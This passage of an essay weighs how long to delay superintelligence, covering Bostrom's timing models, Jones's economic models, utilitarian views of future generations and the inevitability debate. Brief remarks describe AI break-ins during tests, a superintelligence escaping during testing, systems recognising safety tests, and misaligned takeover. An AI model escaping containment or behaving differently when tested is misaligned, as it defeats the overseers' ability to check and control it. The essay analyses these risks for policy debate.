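(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years instead of 31, but a commenter pointed out that this is a mistake, and the formula agrees with the commenter.)

On this model, long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and alignment research progresses fairly slowly. If progress is fast, the work is soon done, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little while people die. Someone who thinks alignment research is hopeless therefore has a reason to launch immediately unless the risk is above 97%. Yudkowsky and Soares, who regard extinction as all but certain, could accept the model and still refuse to launch.

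### The death rate is too high

Bostrom's two figures for deaths are inconsistent. His model's annual death rate of 2.5% would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, roughly three times the real figure of 170,000.

The discrepancy arises because Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. Most people die when they are old, so few of those alive today will die in the next year, and their death rate will climb as they age. The average can still be 40 years, but far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies.

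With the actual death rate of 0.76% and safety progress still at 10% a year, the launch threshold is (0.0076 − 0.0007)/(0.0076 + 0.105), or about 6% instead of 18.6%. This figure is right only for the near term, because the death rate of people now alive rises as they age, and the threshold rises with it. The next table therefore starts their death rate at 0.76% and raises it by 0.062 percentage points a year, which keeps their average remaining life at about 40 years.

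| Initial risk | Best delay with Bostrom's constant death rate | Best delay with a realistic, rising one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 10% | None | About 3 years |
| 20% | 8 months | About 7 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | About 13 years |

So the correction matters most at moderate risks, which many AI researchers consider plausible. At a 10% risk, launching at once is best under Bostrom's basic model, while the corrected model supports a three-year moratorium if research reduces the risk by 10% a year. The corrected model still doesn't support a halt of many decades.

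One commenter worried that rerunning a model that counts only the living would justify a new delay each time. This doesn't happen in Bostrom's version, because the risk falls between runs and the remaining delay gets shorter. But the worry has some merit with realistic death rates. If planners count each year's newborns as people now alive, the average death rate stays near 0.76%, the threshold stays near 6%, and a 20% risk justifies a delay of about 11 years rather than seven.

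### Impatience, better lives and dislike of risk

Bostrom adds three complications to the basic model. This table shows the best delay at each stage, with the original 2.5% death rate and safety progress of 10% a year.

| Model | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
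| The same, and people are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting means giving less weight to a year of life the further away it is. It favors more caution here because most of the benefit lies centuries ahead, while the danger is immediate. A discount rate of 3% lowers the limit from 97% to 44%, so most of the risk the model appears to allow comes from giving a year of life in 3300 the same weight as one next year.

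If life after superintelligence would also be better, people have more reason to hurry, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, launching immediately would be best only if the risk were below about 34%. At higher risks, a short delay would improve people's chance of getting it. A large enough improvement in life also reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

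Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. Bostrom represents this reluctance with a standard utility function in which each extra year is worth a little less than the last, and takes its curvature (0.26) from studies in health economics. That curvature is mild enough that, ignoring discounting, somebody with this utility function would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling their remaining life. Many people would probably refuse that too, and the more averse they are to such gambles, the longer they should want to wait.

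### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The basic model assumes that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Neither assumption is realistic, so Bostrom splits the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody can build AGI yet, and researchers have to study weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but its developers have not deployed it widely. They can experiment on it and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress. In the main scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that. It then falls by only 2% a year.

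If AGI were available today with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the best pause would be 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the two fast periods. That pause would cut the risk roughly in half, to about 10.5%. At a 5% risk the best pause would be under four months, and at 80% about six years.

This is why Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety improves by 5% a year until AGI arrives. If developers keep to that schedule, they should pause for about nine months afterwards and launch at a risk of about 9.4%. If they could have AGI immediately, they should pause for 1.3 years and launch at about 10.5%. Hurrying brings the benefits four and a half years sooner but adds about one percentage point of risk. Even at the real death rate, about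 3.4% of the population would die in those four and a half years, so hurrying looks worthwhile.

But this advice assumes that the burst of progress will happen and that catastrophe can occur only at launch. The AI break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. If a superintelligence could also get out during testing, the second phase would itself be dangerous, and reaching it early would expose people to that danger with less preparation. The advice also depends on the pause taking place. Bostrom observes that the leading developers are only months apart, so a company that stopped alone would soon lose its lead, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong.

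Safety tests can make the pause more useful. Bostrom models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and considers seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. The developer runs a test each time research has reduced the risk by a fifth. A system with a 20% risk has a 20% chance of failing a test, so the tests are good at catching very dangerous systems but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then to let the test results determine when to launch, rather than fix a date in advance. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward by about two years and slightly raises the risk. Tests would be much less useful if the system could recognise them.

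The background death rate may also change before launch. Systems just short of AGI might help terrorists make bioweapons, which would favour a shorter pause, while treatments for ageing that did not require AGI would favour a longer one. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that such treatments would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, because most people alive today could then expect to live to see it.

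### Who gains from hurrying

These results are averages, and people differ greatly in what they lose by waiting. Putting a person's own death rate into Bostrom's threshold formula, in place of the average, shows how much. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying this year should want to launch at any risk below about 32%, assuming safety progress of 10% a year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to give everyone. This person loses almost nothing by waiting a year, so even a small reduction in risk is worth the delay.

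Some ethicists give more weight to benefits that go to people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this shortens the best delay. Sick, old and poor people have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many of them can't wait for better odds. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, because life expectancy there is so much lower.

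It is less clear whether an old person counts as badly off. Someone of 85 may have little time left but has already had a long life. Bostrom considers the view that life is like a cup that is full at about 70, so that further years add little. This view would favour much longer delays, because the old would gain less from a launch and the young could lose most of their lives. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks people undervalue extra years by associating old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Those patients clearly wanted to live, but they might not have been willing to risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

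Bostrom answers that such concerns roughly cancel out, because young people also care about their parents and grandparents. That seems too quick, since a grandmother who would refuse to endanger her grandchildren for her own sake may not want them to accept the danger for her sake either.

The argument from priority also assumes that the worst off would get the treatments. One commenter asked what would happen if only billionaires got them. Suppose 10% of people would live for 1,400 years and everyone else for 40. Average life expectancy would be 176 years, and launching would still raise the average at any risk up to 77%. But nine people in ten would bear the risk and get no extra years of life. If the poor were mostly among them, giving priority to the worse off would be a reason to wait.

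### Critics and replies

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for future work. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this a kind of deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless policy that the calculations favour. He accuses Bostrom of publishing a case for speed now and leaving future generations for a later paper, which a misaligned AI might prevent anyone from reading. Bostrom states that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit nevertheless predicted on LessWrong that people would quote the surgery metaphor as a reason to accelerate and forget the assumptions. Bostrom replied that this was plausible and that he has no special talent for staying on message. He also said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered,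 but regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics that is worth studying separately.

Kulveit's main objection was that the models count only the length and quality of people's lives, while people alive today also want their children to flourish, the world not to end and their surroundings to make sense to them. Häggström suspects that if you asked an ordinary person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd and would not accept even a 1% risk, let alone 20% or 95%. An advocate of the models could reply that such people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström considers that an unattractive kind of paternalism when acting on it may kill everyone.

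This is a serious problem for a utilitarian who wants to satisfy people's preferences, and even a modest concern for future people changes the results a lot. One commenter reran the basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years. By then the risk would be about 6%, and the people making the sacrifice would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

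Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of a sociopath who will kill anyone to survive. He argued that under this view, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Without discounting, the go/no-go model comes close to that result, because a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years is enough to justify the gamble. With a 3% discount rate, the chance of success would have to be at least 56%. Bostrom answered that governments in practice care little about people in the far future or about foreigners. Habryka replied that governments plan for climate change and nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everybody became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to live happily.

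Another commenter asked readers to imagine killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call this monstrous, but the go/no-go model rates it the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the expected number of life-years is equal. The certain killing even seems better in one respect, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model only calculates what would raise life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He added that a lottery with such unequal results is bad in its own way, and that killing people may differ morally from letting technology progress. This moral distinction is a large concession, because if it matters how people die and who causes it, a calculation of life-years can't settle whether a developer may take the risk.

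Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Bostrom had told Kulveit that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that analysing the tradeoffs can inform a decision whoever makes it. Bostrom expects the actual decision about AI to come from processes that are far from ideal, so he asks how people might nudge them. That justifies doing the calculation, but it doesn't explain why people who would rather wait should have to undergo the operation.

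Two further objections concern outcomes that the models omit. The commenter cousin_it pointed out that death may not be the worst possibility. An AI that obeyed a few powerful people could let them dominate everybody else forever, and living 1,400 years would then make things worse. Adding a chance of such an outcome would lower every threshold. Another commenter, quetzal_rainbow, noted that the case for gambling on superintelligence is also a case for cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If cryonics fails, only people who were already dead lose anything. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-aging medicine would justify a longer delay, but said that hardly anybody signs up for cryonics and that research on aging has been slow. He suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research. If it does, Scher and colleagues'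 agreement, which leaves today's safe applications in use, would cause fewer deaths than the raw toll implies.

### Jones and the value of getting richer

The benefit Bostrom considers is mostly extra years of life, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones started with money. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he imagines that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it runs. Society can use it for as long as it likes and then switch it off, keeping the wealth. Jones asks how long a utilitarian would leave it on.

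The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and when it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. That ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra consumption. It is best to stop when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10.

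| γ | Years AI runs | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

So a utilitarian might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or switch the AI off within five years, depending on the value of γ, which economists have debated for decades. The answers differ so much because, when γ is above 1, extra consumption can add only so much to the value of life. If γ is 2 and life today is worth 6 units, no amount of consumption can raise that value above 7, so even for infinite wealth people should accept at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction.

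Longer lives don't run into this ceiling. As Bostrom notes, Jones finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Suppose AI cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Without discounting, that would justify a one-off extinction risk of up to 50%, whatever the value of γ. With a 1% discount rate, the limit would be 25%. Bostrom and Jones can seem so far apart because expecting AI to cure ageing can justify large risks, whereas expecting it mainly to make people richer calls for great caution.

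Both comparisons change if there are more options than AI or nothing. Houlden (2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's paper for non-economists, adds the options of pausing to work on safety and of growing without advanced AI. These options weaken the case for accepting a high risk. If the economy will grow anyway, only the extra growth counts as a benefit of AI, and if a pause makes AI safer, the wealth can come later with less risk.

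### Spending money instead of time

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), begins with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade at least that high.

At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones then builds a fuller model and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year, roughly $300 billion for the United States, is justified in most scenarios considered, even if future generations count for nothing.

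This is more consistent with Bostrom's results than it may seem. In his timing model, the best way to lower the risk without a long delay is to speed up safety research. If the initial risk is 50% and extra money raises the yearly reduction in risk from 10% to 50%, the best delay falls from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to 3.4%. Nobody knows whether money can speed up research that much, and if it can't, delay is the only way left to lower the risk.

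Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that, by the cost-benefit analysis governments already use, governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Their case doesn't rely on the argument from future generations, which they think democratic governments can't adopt because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

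## The utilitarian case when future generations count

Shulman and Thornley set future generations aside, but a utilitarian who thinks possible people matter as much as existing ones has to count them. The deaths caused by delaying advanced AI for a few years then look small compared with the risk that there will be no later generations.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed, which seems to favor hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. Advanced technology might draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time, so each century of delay in settling it loses about 10³⁸ potential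 lives, or 10²⁹ every second. Even if only biological humans are possible, with ten billion around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

But galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use these resources at a steady rate for one billion years, a year's delay would lose only a billionth of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of ten million years, or 1% of a billion. Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because the resources should last longer than a billion years. He concludes that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk far ahead of speed.

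If only people alive today count, a one-year pause must cut the risk by 0.76 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it causes. If future generations count too, Bostrom's 2003 reasoning implies that a cut of one ten-millionth of a percentage point is enough to justify the pause. Bostrom also noted in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people would have to balance speed against safety, so his argument then doesn't contradict his later work on timing.

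The argument supports a long delay but not a permanent ban. If humanity never develops the technology to settle other stars, nearly as many future lives are lost as if it had died out.

### When to stop waiting

Delay is also risky because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. An aligned superintelligence could perhaps prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. In a simple model of this tradeoff, an aligned superintelligence would end all other existential risks, a misaligned one would kill everyone, and the only aim is for humanity to survive.

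Let q be the chance that launching today is fatal, g the fraction by which a year of safety research reduces that chance, and b the chance of some other existential catastrophe during the year. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − q. Waiting a year succeeds with probability (1 − b)(1 − (1 − g)q). Waiting is better as long as

gq > b(1 − (1 − g)q)

The rule is to wait as long as a year's delay would cut AI risk by more than the chance that another catastrophe strikes that year and spoils a launch that would have gone well. When AI risk is fairly low, that chance is roughly the risk of another catastrophe that year.

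Suppose AI risk is 20% and research reduces it by a tenth each year, so the next year of research removes two percentage points. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting is better until AI risk has fallen to about 1%, but if the background risk is 1% a year, waiting is better only until AI risk reaches about 9%.

| Initial AI risk | Best delay, background risk 0.1% a year | Best delay, background risk 1% a year |
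|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 years | None |
| 10% | 22 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 29 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 38 years | 17 years |

With an initial risk of 20% and the lower background risk, waiting 29 years raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 96%. But if the background risk is really 1%, waiting 29 years lowers the chance to 74%, so launching immediately would have been better.

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and the chance of one from AI at one in ten. That leaves a little under 0.1% a year for all other causes, so on Ord's figures the left-hand column is the better guide, and the best wait there is decades long. In the model that counted only people alive today, with realistic death rates, the best wait at a 20% risk was about seven years.

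But a halt can also create background risk. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone builds a deadly system in secret, the right-hand column applies even in an otherwise safe world. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recommends measures that are useful whichever risk is larger, such as speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Better defences against pandemics, for instance, would make a long delay safer.

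### Do possible people count?

Bostrom's argument is strongest under total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. Creating a happy person adds to the sum just as making an existing person happier does. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad recalls Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Today the second war would kill only 82 million more people than the first, but Parfit thought it would be many times worse because of all the people who would never live.

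Other theories give those people less weight or none:

- On the neutrality view, it is good to make people happy but neither good nor bad to make happy people. Extinction is then bad mainly for those who die in it.
- Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by well-being per person, so a trillion extra lives add nothing unless they are better than average.
- Critical-level theories count a new life as an improvement only if it is well above the point of being barely worth living.
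- Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, which extinction would end.

In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen considers the negative utilitarian argument for extinction and another based on animal welfare, but still thinks extinction would be very bad.

Total utilitarianism implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than billions of people with excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Since every theory on the list also has results that most people find hard to accept, a careful person might spread their confidence across several of them. Someone who gives total utilitarianism only a 10% chance of being right, and weights its values by that probability, still finds that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a million years of delay. But this calculation assumes that the theories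 measure value on a common scale, and it lets the theory with the largest numbers determine the result.

### Would humanity last long enough?

Thorstad accepts total utilitarianism for the sake of argument but questions the figure of a billion years. If each century has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries like this one. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% is worth only a twentieth of a century, or about five years, because something else would probably kill everyone fairly soon.

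In Thorstad's model, a higher risk of extinction makes a given reduction in that risk less valuable, although people who want more effort to go into preventing extinction usually stress how high the risk is. Similarly, someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, should do a great deal to survive the weekend. If the same danger will continue every day for a year, they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

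Bostrom's conclusion can still hold if the danger is temporary. Suppose the 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.01% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts for 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad is not convinced by the usual reasons to expect such a drop. Humanity might grow wiser or spend more on safety as it gets richer, but probably not enough to reduce the risk that far. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

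Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that matters most here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Matthew Rendall takes it up in a reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024). Unlike nuclear war, which could happen in any century, superintelligence is largely a danger that humanity passes through once. A benign superintelligence might also suppress the other risks permanently. Rendall guesses that the chance of something securing humanity's long-term survival is 5–10%. At 5%, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is still worth about 500,000 years of delay. For that figure to fall to 50 years, the chance of lasting safety would have to be one in 200,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could be sure it is that low. I think Rendall's argument is the stronger one, but somebody who wants to ban superintelligence forever can't use the part that relies on superintelligence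 to suppress the other risks.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) also objects that the number of people a region could support is a poor forecast of how many will live there. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then shrink. One projection, which assumes 1.66 births per woman, is that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion, a percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 300 million future lives and 82 million present ones, or about six years of the deaths that delay would cause, rather than ten million years. However, current birth rates are weak evidence about a world with superintelligence, and Thorstad acknowledges that digital minds designed to value expansion might fill far more of the available space than humans would.

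### Discounting the future

Even a low discount rate would overturn Bostrom's conclusion. At a rate of 1% a year, delaying the whole future by one year makes it worth about 1% less, however large it is and however fast it grows. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then justify about one year of delay, or about ten years at a discount rate of 0.1%. Bostrom writes that some discounting would not change the conclusion, but this holds only for rates far lower than those governments use.

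Whether a discount is reasonable depends on the reason for it. Pure time preference means counting a benefit for less simply because it comes later. At 1% a year, one death today would matter more than 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now, which many philosophers find indefensible. Discounting because the future people may never exist is much easier to justify. Thorstad points out that a high, constant risk of extinction lowers the weight of future benefits much as pure time preference does, but without treating anyone's life as less important. This discount depends on good reasons to think the risk will stay high, so it has the same weakness as the four-century estimate.

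### Tiny probabilities of vast value

In 2013 Bostrom calculated that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. This arithmetic apparently implies that we should let 100 million people die for a reduction in risk too small to detect. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of enormous value outweigh everything else.

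Thorstad adds that the cut is more ambitious than it sounds, because it applies to the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk must stay below about two in a million in every century.

One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but small risks add up, as they do across several companies' training runs. With a cutoff of one in a million, a developer could ignore the risk from each of 10,000 steps that carried a one-in-two-million chance of extinction, even though the total risk would be about 0.5%.

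The fanaticism objection is a serious problem for Bostrom's most extreme claims, but the case for a moratorium does not depend on them. If a ten-year halt would cut AI risk from 20% to 7%, it can be defended without relying on tiny probabilities. The objection is stronger against an engineer who resigns to save 10³⁸ lives, since one resignation changes the odds very little.

### Can anyone foresee the effects?

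Small actions can have enormous consequences that nobody can predict. Thorstad gives the example of a driver who runs over the future founder of a world government, or perhaps the founder's chief opponent. Similarly, rival countries could learn to cooperate through a moratorium, or a future tyrant could use the inspection system it created.

Many people who care about the long-term future reply that extinction is an exception, because it is permanent. We can't predict what our descendants will do in the year 5000, but we know we won't have any if everyone dies this century. They conclude that preventing extinction is good as long as the future is likely to be worth living in. Thorstad answers that if earlier calculations left out several factors that changed the result by orders of magnitude, they probably left out others too.

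That should lower confidence in a figure like ten million years, but it does not favour building superintelligence, because the effects of doing so are at least as hard to foresee. Arrow and Fisher's point about keeping choices open still favours a halt that people can lift, but not one that would be hard to end.

### Would AI successors make up for the loss?

A superintelligence that killed everyone would still exist afterwards and might go on to settle the galaxy, whereas an asteroid would leave no civilisation behind. A utilitarian is supposed to care about well-being wherever it occurs, so perhaps little would be lost if AI systems replaced people.

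The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humanity ought to arrange its own extinction once it can create artificial beings with much better lives. He assumes that people will be able to build conscious minds with whatever traits they choose, including freedom from ageing and cruelty. He also relies on the principle that we should greatly improve future generations' lives when we would sacrifice comparatively little, even if doing so changes who those generations are. Land and energy that support a human could then do more good supporting an artificial being. Under Shiller's proposal, people would have fewer children, but nobody would be killed or forbidden to have children. A small number of humans might remain for the sake of diversity.

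Shiller's argument hardly supports rushing to build advanced AI. The successors Shiller describes have good lives because their designers chose their traits, so a misaligned AI would not be one of them. Anyone who wants these successors should want developers to learn how to build them first.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett at MIRI) claims that privileging human values over AI values, including those of misaligned systems, is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) argues that unaligned AI might be more or less likely than aligned AI to create conscious beings. For a total utilitarian, the value of alignment research is therefore very uncertain and plausibly close to zero, though the research is more clearly beneficial on some other moral views.

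Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, which accompanies their book. They say they care about minds of every kind, but think a superintelligence built with today's methods might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. They add that it would use up resources other civilisations, human or alien, might have needed. Soares imagines an AI that burns every living thing for fuel and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody enjoys.

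Even if a future under misaligned AI had 90% of the value of one shaped by humans, a takeover would lose a tenth of the total, and cutting its probability by one percentage point would still be worth a million years of delay. Barnett's argument therefore requires the two futures to be almost equally good on average, a very specific belief when nobody knows what a misaligned AI would want. A civilisation that includes people trying to create good lives seems more likely to create them than one whose aims arose by accident. Still, if conscious AI successors would be better off than humans, a total utilitarian might have to welcome them, and many people would regard that as a reason to reject total utilitarianism.

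Even if the successors flourished, a violent takeover would kill more than 8 billion people. People could also harm AI systems, by creating ones that deserve moral consideration and then abusing them. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that acceptable AI development must avoid both mistreating such systems and creating unaligned ones that threaten humanity.

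### Why a utilitarian might want firm rules

The calculations so far have assumed an impartial planner, but the companies building AI may make the decision themselves. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance each year that a rival will beat it to superintelligence, and considers that as bad as extinction. If the stopping rule uses that 10% as the background risk, and safety still improves by a tenth a year, the company would launch at any AI risk below about 53%. Humanity as a whole, facing a background risk of 0.1%, should wait until the AI risk is about 1%. Even a safety breakthrough could do harm in this situation, because cutting the AI risk from 60% to 50% would lead the company to launch.

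Developers may also launch a dangerous system by honest mistake. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous systems, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its own is safe enough. If each acts on its own judgement, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them launches. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. If a launch required three of the five to agree, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall below 1%. In reality, the developers' errors would not be independent, since they use similar methods and all gain from optimism, which is a reason to give outsiders a say.

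A rule utilitarian judges actions by whether they follow the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. An act utilitarian judges each action by its own consequences, but may still support a binding rule because people often misjudge those consequences. Either could favour a rule that forbids developers from launching an AI system based only on their own risk estimates.

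Such a rule will sometimes delay a safe system. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. The rule is worth having if it reduces the chance of a fatal launch by more than that.

Rules matter more when the number of possible future lives is huge. If 10³⁸ lives are at stake, a developer can justify almost any recklessness by claiming to be slightly more likely than its rivals to build AI safely, and an opponent can justify sabotage or murder in the same way. The possible benefit always exceeds the harm, so a firm prohibition can restrain people who are overconfident about their effect on the odds when the calculation can't.

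The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. His objection is fair when somebody can reliably recognise the exceptions. A developer with billions of dollars at stake in the launch is badly placed to recognise them, which is a reason to let someone else decide when to make one.

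## Whether advanced AI will arrive whatever governments do

A rule against launching superintelligence is worth little if the people most likely to launch it can ignore it. According to the inevitability thesis, somebody will build advanced AI whatever policies governments adopt, so every such rule is futile. But the thesis runs together four claims, and a person can accept one of them and reject the rest:

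- **Eventual arrival:** somebody will build advanced AI sooner or later.
- **Date:** it will arrive at about the same time whatever governments do.
- **Actor:** about the same kind of organisation will build it, such as a large American company.
- **Form:** it will be about the same kind of system, with the same dangers.

Even if advanced AI is bound to arrive eventually, when and how it arrives still matter, so inevitability is an objection only to a permanent ban. Supporters of a moratorium want to delay it, and the utilitarian calculations that favoured delay mostly called for between a few months and a few decades. Moving the work from private companies to an international project would change who builds it, and safety conditions would change how it is built.

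### Why someone will probably build it

A detailed recent defence of inevitability comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the bottom. (This is Matthew Barnett, not Peter Barnett of MIRI.)

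Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science. AI seems to fit this pattern. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

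This is good evidence that no single inventor matters much. If Bell had given up, people would have had Gray's telephone, and if one engineer resigns from an AI company, the others will probably carry on. But nobody was trying to stop both Bell and Gray, so we can learn little from cases like theirs about what happens when governments restrict all rivals at once. Merton also based his pattern on discoveries that people did make, which leaves out technologies that everyone left alone.

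Very valuable inventions can go undeveloped for years even when nobody opposes them. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a more careful version of the argument, the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Neglecting a field would only postpone the result, because progress elsewhere would eventually make the neglected work so easy that it took only a tiny effort. Bostrom allows that the conjecture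 could be false, for instance if some possible technology is too difficult ever to develop.

The conjecture supports only the claim that advanced AI will eventually arrive. Bostrom leaves open when and in what order people will obtain capabilities, and whether they will use them. The conjecture is also about capabilities rather than particular machines. After the Montreal Protocol of 1987, manufacturers phased out the chlorofluorocarbons that were destroying the ozone layer, but people still had refrigerators. If narrower AI systems could cure most diseases, people might similarly get the cures without superintelligence.

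Falling costs also make it hard to believe that a ban could be permanent. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today and better algorithms cut the computing it needs by two-thirds each year. After ten years the same run would cost about $17,000, even if chips got no cheaper. A ban would then have to restrain companies, governments and eventually hobbyists, whereas today it would have to restrain only a few very rich organisations. But the calculation assumes that algorithm research continues, which is why the proposed global halt would restrict that research too.

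Barnett and colleagues argue that rivalry adds to the pressure to adopt AI, since it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work and a nation that refuses it will fall far behind the rest of the world. They think efforts to stop a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but did not contain Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but doubt that they can forgo it entirely. So despite its title, their essay does not argue that advanced AI will arrive on a fixed date.

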